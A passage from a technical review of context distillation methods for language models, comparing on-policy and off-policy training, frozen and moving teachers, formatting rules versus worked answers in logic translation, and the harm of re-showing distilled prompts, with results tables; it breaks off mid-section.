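SIEVE trains its student on the teacher's answers. On-Policy Context Distillation (OPCD), which Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in February 2026, trains the student on its own answers instead, using the reverse KL over the student's 256 most probable tokens as the loss. The researchers distilled both system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) and lessons that a model had written for itself after solving mathematics problems or playing simple games.

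### Two system prompts

An automated method called MetaSPO had optimised both system prompts. The medical prompt instructs the model to weigh the options carefully, rely on established knowledge and explain its choice, but it contains no medical facts. The test questions come from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions. The safety prompt is for judging whether a short text is offensive or hateful. Its five guidelines include separating opinion from fact and noticing sarcasm, and the last sets the answer format.

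These prompts mostly give advice, unlike a discount rule, which determines the correct price. The scores therefore measure how often the student answers correctly, and only indirectly whether it follows the prompt.

In each case the teacher was a frozen copy of the student's original weights with the prompt added. Training lasted 50 steps of 128 answers, and the loss used no correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on about 500 held-out questions per task:

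| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

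On-policy training did better in five of the six rows, by 1 to 5 points. With 500 questions, the smaller gaps could be chance.

The untrained model's score of 30.7 percent is odd because guessing should do better on yes-or-no safety questions. The model may have refused to discuss hateful texts, or left out the tags that the scoring program looks for. If so, much of the rise to 83 percent came from learning to give an answer the program could score. Snell and colleagues' student models similarly gained a lot just by learning what the task was. Wang and colleagues measured 60.8 percent for the same model without a system prompt, which makes this explanation more likely.

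### Rules that a model works out by playing

The two games take place on small grids that the model sees as text. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares, two of them holes, to reach a goal. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The model has up to five turns.

Ye and colleagues removed some of the rules so that the model had to infer them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, prints the missing text. In Frozen Lake, the model is no longer told that H marks a hole and G the goal. In Sokoban, it is no longer told which symbol is the box, that it must push the box to the target, or that it cannot pull. For both games, it is told only to reach "the goal" in as few steps as possible.

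The model then builds up its own rulebook:

1. It plays a game, and the software records its moves and the game's replies.
2. It reads the record and writes one or two general lessons about the rules or a good strategy.
3. The software joins the lessons from up to 30 games into one text.
4. The teacher receives this text in its prompt, and the student trains without it.

Some of the lessons are wrong. One Frozen Lake lesson describes the holes as walls, which does little harm because the player should avoid both. The Sokoban lessons that Dong and colleagues print contain a more serious error, that the box is an obstacle and the player should walk to the target. A player who follows them may sometimes push the box onto the target by accident, which could be why such lessons help at all. Anyone who read the lessons before training could correct the mistake, which Biddulph and colleagues see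 as the advantage of keeping updates readable.

Ye and colleagues produced 300 of these texts per task. For their main comparison they used the one that scored highest on separate validation problems:

| Task | Model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
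| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |

The Sokoban test had 128 games, so on-policy training won by three games.

A text that helps one model may not help another. Dong and colleagues distilled lessons into a Frozen Lake student with 1.7 billion parameters. It won 31.1 percent of games with lessons from its own play, but 22.7 percent with lessons from a model more than twice its size. In mathematics, Ye and colleagues found that putting an 8-billion-parameter model's lessons in smaller models' prompts could make the smaller models worse. The smaller models improved when the large model read the lessons and acted as their teacher. A shop should therefore test its rules on the model that will be the teacher, even if they work well on other models.

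### Why the students beat their in-context baselines

Every student in the two tables did better than the untrained model with the same text in its prompt. Ye and colleagues point out that the student has practised on training questions that the untrained model never saw. Dong and colleagues add that the teacher works like a reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the reward for each token:

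rₜ = log P_teacher(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token gets a positive reward if the context c makes it more likely. Once the student matches a frozen teacher exactly, all the rewards are zero, so the formula alone doesn't explain how a student can outperform its teacher. As in the shop example, the student probably learns what the teacher does in most answers but not its occasional mistakes.

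Part of the advantage may also come from how the researchers chose which results to report. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the student's weights) every two steps, or 25 per run. For the games and mathematics, they reported the highest test accuracy of any checkpoint, and for the system prompts, the average of the best three. They made no such selection for the in-context baseline.

As a rough calculation, suppose that all 25 checkpoints would win half of their Sokoban games in the long run. Over 128 games, each score would typically be off by about 4.4 points, and the best of 25 independent scores would average about 59 percent, 9 points above their true win rate. Checkpoints from one run are similar, so the real effect should be smaller, but it could still be large compared with the Sokoban student's 5.5-point gain over its baseline.

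Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always using the last checkpoint, and they averaged the scores over ten random seeds. They also did not pick the best lessons, which probably explains why the Sokoban scores were much lower:

| Game | No lessons | Lessons in context | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The students still beat their baselines in the games, so the effect seems real there. The evidence for system prompts is weaker. When Wang and colleagues reran the method with prompts optimised for each model and averaged the last three checkpoints, the student beat its baseline in only one of eight settings.

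The test questions and game maps also came from the same sources as the training data, so the scores are evidence that the student generalises to new inputs from those sources. They do not show whether it would classify hateful messages correctly on a website with a different style of writing.

### What the students kept

On-policy training is supposed to protect a model's other abilities, because the student trains on text close to what it would have written. Ye and colleagues' clearest support for this comes from Frozen Lake with randomly chosen lessons. The student initially scored 67.3 percent on IF-Eval, the general test of instruction-following. It scored 67.1 percent after on-policy training and 65.1 percent after off-policy training, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. For mathematics and Sokoban, the two methods differed by at most half a point.

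In another test, the researchers distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, then asked the student medical questions. On-policy training left the student's medical accuracy almost unchanged, roughly 4 points higher than that of the student trained off-policy.

The off-policy students trained on the teacher's answers and also used forward KL, so they differed in two ways. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) varied these choices separately in 1,200 training runs, using teachers that read a worked solution to each question instead of a set of rules. Switching between teacher-written and student-written answers changed the average score on five general tests by less than one point in the median comparison. Forward KL lowered a Qwen model's score by about half a point and slightly raised a Ministral model's.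 Neither effect seems large enough to explain a gap of 4 points, which may be specific to the safety and medical tasks. On-policy training doesn't guarantee retention, since Wang and colleagues saw a Llama model's safety accuracy fall substantially during on-policy medical training.

### Frozen and moving teachers

Ye and colleagues also tried updating the teacher during training to keep its weights identical to the student's. Sokoban accuracy was then 18.8 percent instead of 53.9, and the medical accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 50.0 percent instead of 56.8. Some of these runs became unstable. The researchers blame the noise of learning from a constantly changing teacher.

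Simple arithmetic suggests a further reason. Suppose that including the seniors' discount in the prompt always adds a fixed amount s to the logit of the right price. A frozen teacher stays at z₀ + s, where z₀ is the student's starting logit, and the student stops changing when it reaches that value. A teacher that shares the student's weights is always at z + s, where z is the student's current logit, so the target stays s ahead however far the student moves. Side effects of the prompt, such as shorter answers or greater confidence, would grow in the same way. Training could still settle if the prompt had less effect once the student knew the rule.

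*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a feedback loop of this kind. Training made the model more confident, and using the updated model as the teacher made the student more confident still. Even a teacher that moved only 5 percent of the way towards the student at each step did worse than a fixed one.

Other experiments favour a teacher that moves occasionally or slowly. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry questions for 100 steps, with a teacher that read feedback on the student's attempts:

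| How the teacher changed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copied the student every step | Stopped early, after collapsing by step 10 |
| Copied the student every 2 steps | 22.5% |
| Never | 69.7% |
| Moved 4% towards the student every step | 71.3% |
| Copied the student every 50 steps | 75.5% |

In a longer run with the best schedule, the student's accuracy collapsed at step 189 and finished at zero. Guo and colleagues argue that a scheduled update can copy the student into the teacher when the student is performing badly, after which the teacher reinforces the fault. They reached 80.6 percent accuracy by copying the student only when its training scores had improved and the length of its answers was not becoming erratic.

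Experiments by Zuin and colleagues may explain why these results differ. Students learned more as the teacher's speed increased, up to a point that depended on the task and the model, and less beyond it. A moving teacher could therefore look better or worse than a frozen one, depending on the speed researchers tried. For a fixed list of rules, a frozen teacher seems the safer starting point, although it cannot get better at applying them.

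### Behaviour that the student never produces

On-policy training corrects what the student writes, so it works badly for behaviour the student never produces. Suppose the shop requires the code SR-15 on every discounted bill. A student that has not seen this rule will almost never write the code, so the teacher has hardly any chance to reinforce it.

Reverse KL makes the problem worse. Its gradient for the logit of token v is:

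q(v) [log (q(v)/p(v)) − KL(q‖p)]

If the teacher gives the first token of the code a probability of 0.9, the student gives it one in a million, and both give the rest to a single other token, the reverse KL gradient is about −0.000016. The forward KL gradient, q(v) − p(v), is about −0.9, more than 50,000 times larger. Using forward KL on the student's own answers would help with the first token, provided the loss includes it. The student would still learn the rest of the code only later, as with the ends of the long answers that Hao and colleagues taught.

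Zuin and colleagues measured the cost of this with tasks that contradict what a model has learned. In one, the compass is rotated by 90 degrees, so that moving "down" on a grid means moving left. The student has to work out coordinates without being told about the change. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters started at 1.5 percent. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with the best teacher speed for each method:

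| Task | Teacher's answers, forward KL | Teacher's answers, reverse KL | Student's answers, forward KL | Student's answers, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated compass | 88 | 78 | 26 | 34 |
| Arithmetic in base nine | 51 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| Chemistry questions | 33 | 33 | 36 | 36 |

Training on the student's own answers worked slightly better for chemistry, which did not require the model to abandon a habit, but far worse for the rotated compass with either KL direction. The shop's discounts probably fall between these two cases, because they change familiar prices but the model has already learned what a discount is.

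### Guided answers and a mask

Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of the same problem in *EDGE-OPD*. They wanted a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself EdgeRunner AI, a name it almost never produced. A paragraph in the teacher's prompt gave the name and told the model to use it whenever a user asked who it was.

EDGE-OPD makes two changes to on-policy training. First, the student writes half of the training answers with the paragraph in its context. The software then removes the paragraph and trains the student to produce the same answers without it. These guided answers resemble teacher-written ones, except that the student's current weights produce them.

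The second change is a mask, which leaves some tokens out of the loss. For each token in an answer, the software compares the teacher's probabilities with and without the paragraph r:

eₜ = log P_teacher(yₜ | r, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Only tokens with eₜ > 0 count. This is meant to teach the name without the side effects of the longer prompt, such as a change in style. The full method also penalises the student for moving away from the original model.

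The researchers asked each student twelve questions such as "Who are you?", several times each, and checked its mathematics on problems from a 2025 competition. The table gives each measure's best score from any checkpoint. The ranges cover two versions, with the paragraph in the system prompt or in the user's message:

| Training | Gave the new name | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53% |
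| Own answers only | 0% | 52% |
| Half guided, no mask | 56–67% | 54–58% |
| Half guided, with mask | 54–58% | 55–58% |
| Half guided, with mask and penalty | 52–56% | 53–56% |

Students trained on guided answers gave the name in over half of their replies, while those trained without them failed completely. The mask was unnecessary for this. Students without it scored slightly higher, but such small differences mean little with so few questions and with several results coming from a single training run. The penalty seems more useful, since students trained with it scored 53 and 56 percent in mathematics at the end of training, compared with 47 and 50 percent without it.

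The mask helped show which tokens taught the student the new name. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained only on tokens that the paragraph made more likely, the student gave the new name half the time. Training only on tokens that the paragraph made less likely, or barely affected, never taught the name.

For the shop, a mask could leave errors uncorrected. In the first jacket example, the rule made 51 much more likely and 60 much less likely. The mask keeps the token if the student writes 51, where eₜ is about 4.2, but discards it if the student writes 60, where eₜ is about −1.9. The student would then depend on guided answers to learn the right price. A rule that bans a word would be even harder to learn, because the mask would discard the word whenever the student used it.

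The mask also failed when the teacher's extra text was a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The best score was 39 percent, below the untrained model's 53 percent. Lazaridis and colleagues think that the tokens with a positive eₜ often revealed the answer to one problem, which did not help with others. Discount rules should suit the mask better, since the same rule applies to many bills.

Besides guided answers, *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) lists other ways to introduce behaviour that a student never tries, such as training on the teacher's answers first or letting the teacher step in while the student writes. Lazaridis and colleagues found that guiding one answer in eight was enough to teach the name. Guiding every answer taught it no better and led to lower mathematics scores.

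## Formatting rules that carry over to other datasets

The experiments so far have mostly tested students on questions from the same source as their training questions. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu and colleagues trained students on one dataset and tested them on two others where the same rules hold. The teacher saw either one short general rule or the correct answer to each training problem. Students did better on the other datasets when the teacher had seen a rule, even though the answers contain far more information.

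### Turning English into logic

Each problem has several premises and a statement. The student translates each of these into first-order logic, a notation for facts and general rules. A program called Vampire then uses the formulas to determine whether the statement is true, false or unknown. The translation counts as correct if Vampire's result is right.

In simplified form, one problem has a premise that Paloma understands lighting if she is attentive to details, and another that she is detail-oriented. A student might translate them like this:

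AttentiveToDetails(Paloma) → UnderstandsLighting(Paloma)

DetailOriented(Paloma)

Suppose the statement is that Paloma understands lighting. Vampire's verdict is "unknown" because it treats the two names as unrelated properties, although a person would see that the two descriptions of Paloma mean the same thing. If the student had written DetailOriented in both lines, the verdict would have been "true". Under the rule for this error, the teacher must use "one fixed predicate name per concept", where a predicate is a property or a relation.

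Yu and colleagues found five common formatting errors in the untrained student's translations and wrote a rule against each. The table gives the percentage of translations that contained each error, in the three datasets they used:

| Rule | Error | ProverQA | ProofWriter | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed output | Vampire cannot read the formulas | 12.5 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Exclusive or | "One or the other but not both" becomes a plain "or" | 30.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
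| Quantifier | A general rule lacks its "for all" (∀) | 14.3 | 28.6 | 11.9 |
| Brackets | Part of a rule lacks the brackets it needs | 7.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| Predicate name | One concept has several names | 2.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The quantifier error would affect a premise such as "every senior citizen gets a discount". The correct formula is ∀x (Senior(x) → Discount(x)). Without the ∀x, Vampire cannot apply the formula to a particular customer.

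Errors like these probably explain why the untrained student did worse with the solver than without it. It got 78.5 percent of ProverQA questions right when it answered them directly and 53.3 percent when it translated them for Vampire.

### How the comparison works

The main student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion. Training was on-policy, with forward KL over the full vocabulary. The researchers compared three kinds of teacher:

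- a teacher with no extra information
- a teacher that sees the correct formulas for each problem
- a teacher that sees one of the five rules, with the same wording for every problem

The baseline in which the teacher gets no extra information matters because a larger model can improve the student even without a rule. Each student trained on 1,200 problems from a single dataset, and each test used 300 problems.

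The main score, pass^4, rewards consistency. The student attempts each problem eight times. If c of the attempts are correct, the problem contributes

C(c, 4) / C(8, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This is the probability that four attempts picked at random from the eight are all correct. Six correct attempts give 15/70, or about 0.21, four give 1/70, and fewer than four give nothing. A student that solves half the problems every time and the other half never would score 50 percent. A student that solves every problem exactly four times out of eight would score only 1.4 percent, although its average accuracy is the same.

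Pass^4 can therefore make a modest difference in accuracy look large. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the quantifier rule raised pass^4 on ProofWriter by 17.1 points but average accuracy by only 9.0.

### Results on the training dataset

The table shows how much the extra information changed the student's pass^4 score on new problems from the dataset it trained on:

| Dataset | Teacher size | Score without extra information | Correct formulas | Best rule | Average of five rules |
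|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | 4 billion | 33.2 | +8.8 | +13.0 (predicate name) | +6.8 |
| ProverQA | 8 billion | 43.8 | +3.2 | +3.9 (exclusive or) | +1.5 |
| ProofWriter | 4 billion | 53.2 | +5.0 | +17.1 (quantifier) | +5.1 |
| ProofWriter | 8 billion | 76.3 | −2.7 | +3.0 (quantifier) | +0.3 |
| ProntoQA | 4 billion | 82.5 | +6.6 | +1.1 (well-formed output) | −3.9 |
| ProntoQA | 8 billion | 79.4 | +9.6 | +0.2 (well-formed output) | −2.2 |

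Before training, the student scored 22.5 on ProverQA, 28.9 on ProofWriter and 42.5 on ProntoQA. Much of the improvement therefore came from the larger teacher alone.

The best rule beat the correct formulas on ProverQA and ProofWriter, but this comparison favours the rules because the researchers had five chances to find a good rule and only one set of correct formulas. The average rule did worse than the formulas in four of the six rows.

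Each result also comes from a single training run. With 300 problems, the standard error of one score can be as high as 2.9 points, not counting variation between runs. In one control, the student trained on its own predictions with no extra information, so it had almost nothing to learn, but its ProofWriter score still fell by 3.0 points. Gaps of three or four points in the table are therefore weak evidence.

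On ProntoQA the correct formulas clearly did better. Yu and colleagues point out that this dataset caused fewer formatting errors and more errors of meaning, which affected 10.7 percent of the untrained student's translations. Unlike a rule about notation, correct formulas can help with errors of meaning.

Error frequency was a poor predictor of which rule would help. Inconsistent names were most common in ProntoQA, but with the smaller teacher the predicate-name rule lowered the ProntoQA score by 15.9 points. On ProverQA, where only 2.8 percent of translations had inconsistent names, the same rule gave the largest gain. Anyone choosing a rule by error frequency would still need to train with it and test the result.

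### Results on the other datasets

For transfer, the researchers used the predicate-name rule when the test was ProverQA, the quantifier rule for ProofWriter and the well-formed-output rule for ProntoQA. The table gives the change in pass^4 relative to a teacher with no extra information. In each cell, the number before the slash is for the 4-billion-parameter teacher and the number after it is for the 8-billion-parameter one:

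| Trained on | Tested on | Correct formulas | Rule chosen for the test dataset | Average of five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | ProofWriter | +1.5 / +2.8 | +14.5 / +7.2 | +8.2 / +1.2 |
| ProverQA | ProntoQA | −5.5 / −7.6 | +0.9 / +2.9 | +1.7 / −1.4 |
| ProofWriter | ProverQA | −14.2 / −13.8 | +4.4 / +3.3 | +1.3 / +1.0 |
| ProofWriter | ProntoQA | −6.2 / −8.9 | +3.2 / +3.6 | +1.3 / +0.2 |
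| ProntoQA | ProverQA | −9.8 / −9.6 | −0.9 / +4.2 | −1.0 / −1.8 |
| ProntoQA | ProofWriter | −14.2 / −8.3 | +8.1 / +0.2 | 0.0 / −2.2 |

The clearest result is that the correct formulas lowered the score in ten of the twelve comparisons, and by 7.8 points on average across all twelve. After training on ProofWriter with the smaller teacher, students scored 32.9 on ProverQA without extra information and 18.7 with the correct formulas, below the untrained student's 22.5.

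The evidence that rules help is weaker. The average gain across all five rules and twelve comparisons was only 0.7 points, and individual rules lowered the score in 26 of 60 cases. But they beat the correct formulas in 56 of the 60, so their advantage over the formulas does not depend on picking the best rule.

The largest gain came from training on ProverQA with the quantifier rule and testing on ProofWriter. The student scored 53.2, the same as a student trained on ProofWriter without extra information. Part of this gain probably has little to do with quantifiers, because all five rules helped in this case. Even the exclusive-or rule added 6.0 points, although ProofWriter contains no exclusive "or".

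An experiment with Olmo 3 models is more convincing because Yu and colleagues had already chosen the rules from the Qwen results. The student had 7 billion parameters and the teacher 32 billion. The table again gives the change in pass^4:

| Trained on | Extra information | ProverQA | ProofWriter | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | Correct formulas | +0.7 | −8.7 | −12.5 |
| ProverQA | Predicate-name rule | +4.7 | +7.9 | −1.3 |
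| ProofWriter | Correct formulas | −10.0 | +17.3 | −1.0 |
| ProofWriter | Quantifier rule | +6.4 | +18.0 | +5.9 |

The rule did 7 to 17 points better than the formulas in all four transfer tests. In three of them it also beat the teacher with no extra information.

These results show transfer to new datasets under favourable conditions, since the problems differ but the task, notation, solver and formatting rules stay the same. The experiments do not test whether a student that has learned to write ∀ would learn a different notation faster.

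### Whether the students learned the rules

A student can score higher without following the rule given to its teacher, so Yu and colleagues counted the errors again after training, on new problems from the training dataset.

The quantifier rule seems to have worked as intended. With the smaller teacher, the share of ProofWriter translations with a missing ∀ fell by 21.9 points when the teacher was given the rule and by 12.4 points when it wasn't. With the larger teacher, the reductions were almost equal, at 22.8 points with the rule and 21.3 without it, perhaps because that teacher wrote ∀ reliably even without the rule.

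The result for the predicate-name rule is harder to explain. On ProverQA with the smaller teacher, inconsistent names became slightly more common after training, by 1.4 points with the rule and 1.0 without it. Unreadable formulas became rarer, by 8.1 points with the rule and 4.5 without it. The rule may have improved the teacher's notation in general, and the student could have learned that improvement without learning the rule. The gain of 4.4 points from ProofWriter to ProverQA is therefore weak evidence that this rule transferred.

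Putting the rules in the untrained student's own prompt lowered its pass^4 score in 11 of 15 combinations of rule and dataset. A small model that cannot use a rule in its prompt would probably be a poor teacher of that rule, so the results may depend on having a larger teacher.

### Why a rule might transfer better than an answer

Yu and colleagues argue that a rule transfers because it applies equally to the training and test datasets, whereas a set of correct formulas applies to only one problem. For example, the rule that seniors get 15 percent off applies to each customer's bill, but seeing that one customer should pay 51 dollars doesn't help the teacher with the next bill.

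*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when a model acted as its own teacher. Training failed in their mathematics tests when the teacher saw information about individual problems, but worked when the information was a shared rule, such as a system prompt. They explain that the student learns a combination of what the teacher would do with each piece of information.

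With forward KL, this combination is an average, like the one a student learns in Snell and colleagues' experiment if it doesn't use the task numbers.

The student can match the teacher exactly when every problem comes with the same rule, because it has nothing to average over. If each problem comes with its own answer instead, the student may have to average over answers it cannot tell apart.

Suppose the correct formulas use the name DetailOriented for Paloma's quality in half of all similar problems and AttentiveToDetails in the other half. A teacher given the formulas can predict the right name, but a student without them can do no better than give each name a probability of 0.5. On-policy training could make this worse. If the student has already written AttentiveToDetails in one line but the correct formulas use DetailOriented, the teacher may push it to switch names in the next line.

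This may be why correct formulas made inconsistent names so much more common on ProverQA. With the smaller teacher, the share of translations with this error rose by 12.6 points, compared with an increase of 1.0 without extra information. The score on ProverQA still went up because the formulas fixed other mistakes, including many of the exclusive "or" errors. On a dataset without any exclusive "or", the student would still use inconsistent names but would lose most of the benefit.

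### Harm from worked solutions in mathematics

Experiments in mathematics also suggest that giving a teacher the answers can make it less useful. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports that when a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could read a full solution, its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 183 per answer to 9.

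The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers the model had written. Accuracy on a 2024 competition fell from 55 to 20 percent when the model had written the answers with the solution in its prompt, but only to 51 percent when it had written them without the solution. Since all the answers were correct, the damage seems to come from imitating the confidence of a model that already had the solution. In a separate test, penalising words of doubt during reinforcement learning also lowered performance, though by less.

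*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closely resembling the one on logic. The student was also a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and before training it averaged 37.2 percent on three mathematics competitions. Training with an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised this to 39.2 percent, but when the teacher also saw full solutions, the student scored only 35.0 percent. Across five models that acted as their own teachers, showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

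However, the damage in those experiments appeared mainly when students could write answers of 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, students performed about as well as they had before training, or better. Yu and colleagues usually set a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a loss of long, careful reasoning probably doesn't fully explain why correct formulas hurt their students.

The loss function also matters. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a teacher that saw a full solution. They tested it on new problems from the training collection and on problems from other sources, and averaged ten runs:

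| Training loss | Same collection | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| Forward KL | 84.1% | 43.8% |
| Reverse KL | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon (a compromise between the two) | 80.7% | 51.8% |
| GeoSD | 82.7% | 60.5% |

GeoSD gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability, and discourages the student from moving far from a recent copy of itself. The teacher was still given the solution, but the student improved on problems from both kinds of source. Yu and colleagues used only forward KL, so correct answers may be less of a disadvantage under a better loss than their results suggest.

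Giving the teacher less specific information can help a little without a new loss function. Tian and colleagues' shortest hint contained only the type of problem. Averaged over three runs, it raised the best scores of students with 4 and 8 billion parameters by 1.0 and 0.5 points compared with full solutions. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full solution with an outline of the problem's starting point, goal, constraints and main steps, which raised average scores by 1.8 to 2.6 points. The outline still describes one particular problem, so something besides generality also makes information useful to a teacher.

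In some experiments, the content of the extra information given to the teacher hardly seems to matter. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had averaged 35.6 percent on four mathematics tests. Its average rose to 59.5 percent when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 67.6 percent when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem. Training may have brought out reasoning the model could already do, but Shrestha and Tessier conclude that neither the scores nor the changes in the student's predictions are enough to show how the solution contributed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that giving the teacher correct final answers was not consistently better than giving it wrong ones.

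So any short instruction might have worked as well as the formatting rules. The exclusive-or rule provides a partial check, because it does not apply to anything in ProofWriter or ProntoQA. When students trained and were tested only on those two datasets, it changed their scores by between −3.1 and +2.0 points. The quantifier rule does apply there. With the smaller teacher, it added 17.1 points on ProofWriter and 8.1 points in transfer from ProntoQA to ProofWriter. With the larger teacher, it added only 3.0 and 0.2 points.

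## What happens when the rules are shown again

Wang and colleagues found that a student that has absorbed a set of rules often does worse when its prompt shows them again. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on-policy with the medical prompt that Ye and colleagues had used. The student then answered 74.8 percent of new medical questions correctly without the prompt, but only 65.3 percent with it. Ye and colleagues had measured 66.4 percent for the untrained model with this prompt, so the trained student did no better than the untrained model when both had the prompt.

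### Why the standard loss allows this

The on-policy loss compares the teacher's probabilities, pₜ, with the student's probabilities without the rules, qₜ. If the student reads the rules as well, its probabilities are

q⁺ₜ(v) = P_student(v | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

These never enter the loss. The same weights produce qₜ and q⁺ₜ, so training changes both, but it corrects only the errors in qₜ.

If the rules shift the trained student's logits by as much as they shifted the original model's, showing the rules again would strengthen both their intended effect and their side effects. In the first jacket example, the rule raised the probability of the correct price, 51, to 70 percent, and a second shift of the same size would raise it to 99 percent. But suppose the discount rules also raise the original model's chance of answering 51 from 1 to 20 percent in a school exercise where the correct answer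 is 60. The distilled student would copy the 20 percent, and a second shift would raise it to 86 percent.

This may be why earlier experiments found the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained LoRA adapters with forward KL on the teacher's answers and then gave the students their prompts again. With worked examples back in the prompt, a Llama 3 model scored 1.4 points higher on school mathematics than the score Meta had published for the same examples. Restoring instructions also often made students follow them better. Applying a prompt's effect twice does no harm if the prompt asks for a sad tone, as one of theirs did, but it can make the answer to a medical question wrong, because only one answer is right.

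The second shift is probably smaller than the first. Wang and colleagues compared a model's hidden states with and without the prompt on 16 Sokoban puzzles, using a similarity score that is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Excluding the last layer, the similarity at the layers where the states differed most was about 0.953 before training and 0.985 after, so the prompt still affected the trained student, but less than before.

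### How often the rules do harm

Wang and colleagues define the harm rate as the share of correct answers that become wrong when the rules return:

Harm = P(wrong with the rules | right without them)

Without the prompt, the Llama model answered about 374 of 500 medical questions correctly. Restoring the prompt turned about 59 of these correct answers into mistakes, a harm rate of 15.7 percent, and corrected only about 11 of the wrong ones.

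A harm rate above zero does not prove that the rules did damage, because a model that samples its answers at random will get some previously correct answers wrong on any second attempt. Random sampling should also turn some wrong answers into correct ones, so a large fall in accuracy is better evidence of damage.

The experiments cover 14 configurations. Eight use four models with medical or safety prompts, four use the games Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and two use general advice on solving mathematics problems. The scores are averages over the last three checkpoints, and each configuration was trained only once.

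In the games, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters whose prompt contained lessons on how to play. The student was either the same model or a smaller one. The table shows the percentage of games won:

| Game | Student size | Untrained, with lessons | Distilled, without lessons | Distilled, with lessons | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 4 billion | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
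| Sokoban | 1.7 billion | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Frozen Lake | 4 billion | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe three patterns. In eight of the 14 configurations, including the first three rows, accuracy fell when the rules were shown again, and the harm rate was high. In others, such as the smaller student in Frozen Lake, the rules still helped, which suggests that the student had not learned everything in them. In the rest, such as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judging hateful texts, the rules made little difference.

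The first pattern includes two different problems. In Sokoban, as with the medical questions, restoring the prompt brought the student back to roughly the score of an untrained model with the same prompt. The student lost the benefit of its training, but anyone who had always kept the rules in the prompt would be hardly worse off. The larger Frozen Lake student fell below its untrained score. With the lessons in the prompt, it won 75.8 percent of games before training and 52.6 percent afterwards. But this student had never absorbed the lessons, since without them it won 65.6 percent of games before training and 63.8 percent afterwards.

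The wording of the lessons may have contributed in Sokoban. One lesson gives five moves "for the board shown", which solve one particular puzzle. A student that already plays well has little to gain from it and might copy the moves on a board where they fail.

A student model may improve without absorbing its prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the optimised medical prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which contains almost nothing to learn. Hao and colleagues trained a student of the same size with a teacher that was told only to answer quickly. The student's average score on three mathematics competitions rose by 17.5 points, compared with 10.6 points when the teacher saw correct solutions. They suggest that much of the gain comes from making the model less uncertain. If a student trained with a medical prompt improves in this way, the prompt has not become redundant,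 and showing it again could bring back the model's old way of answering.

### Holding the two answers together

To reduce the harm, Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which they call No-Context Anchoring:

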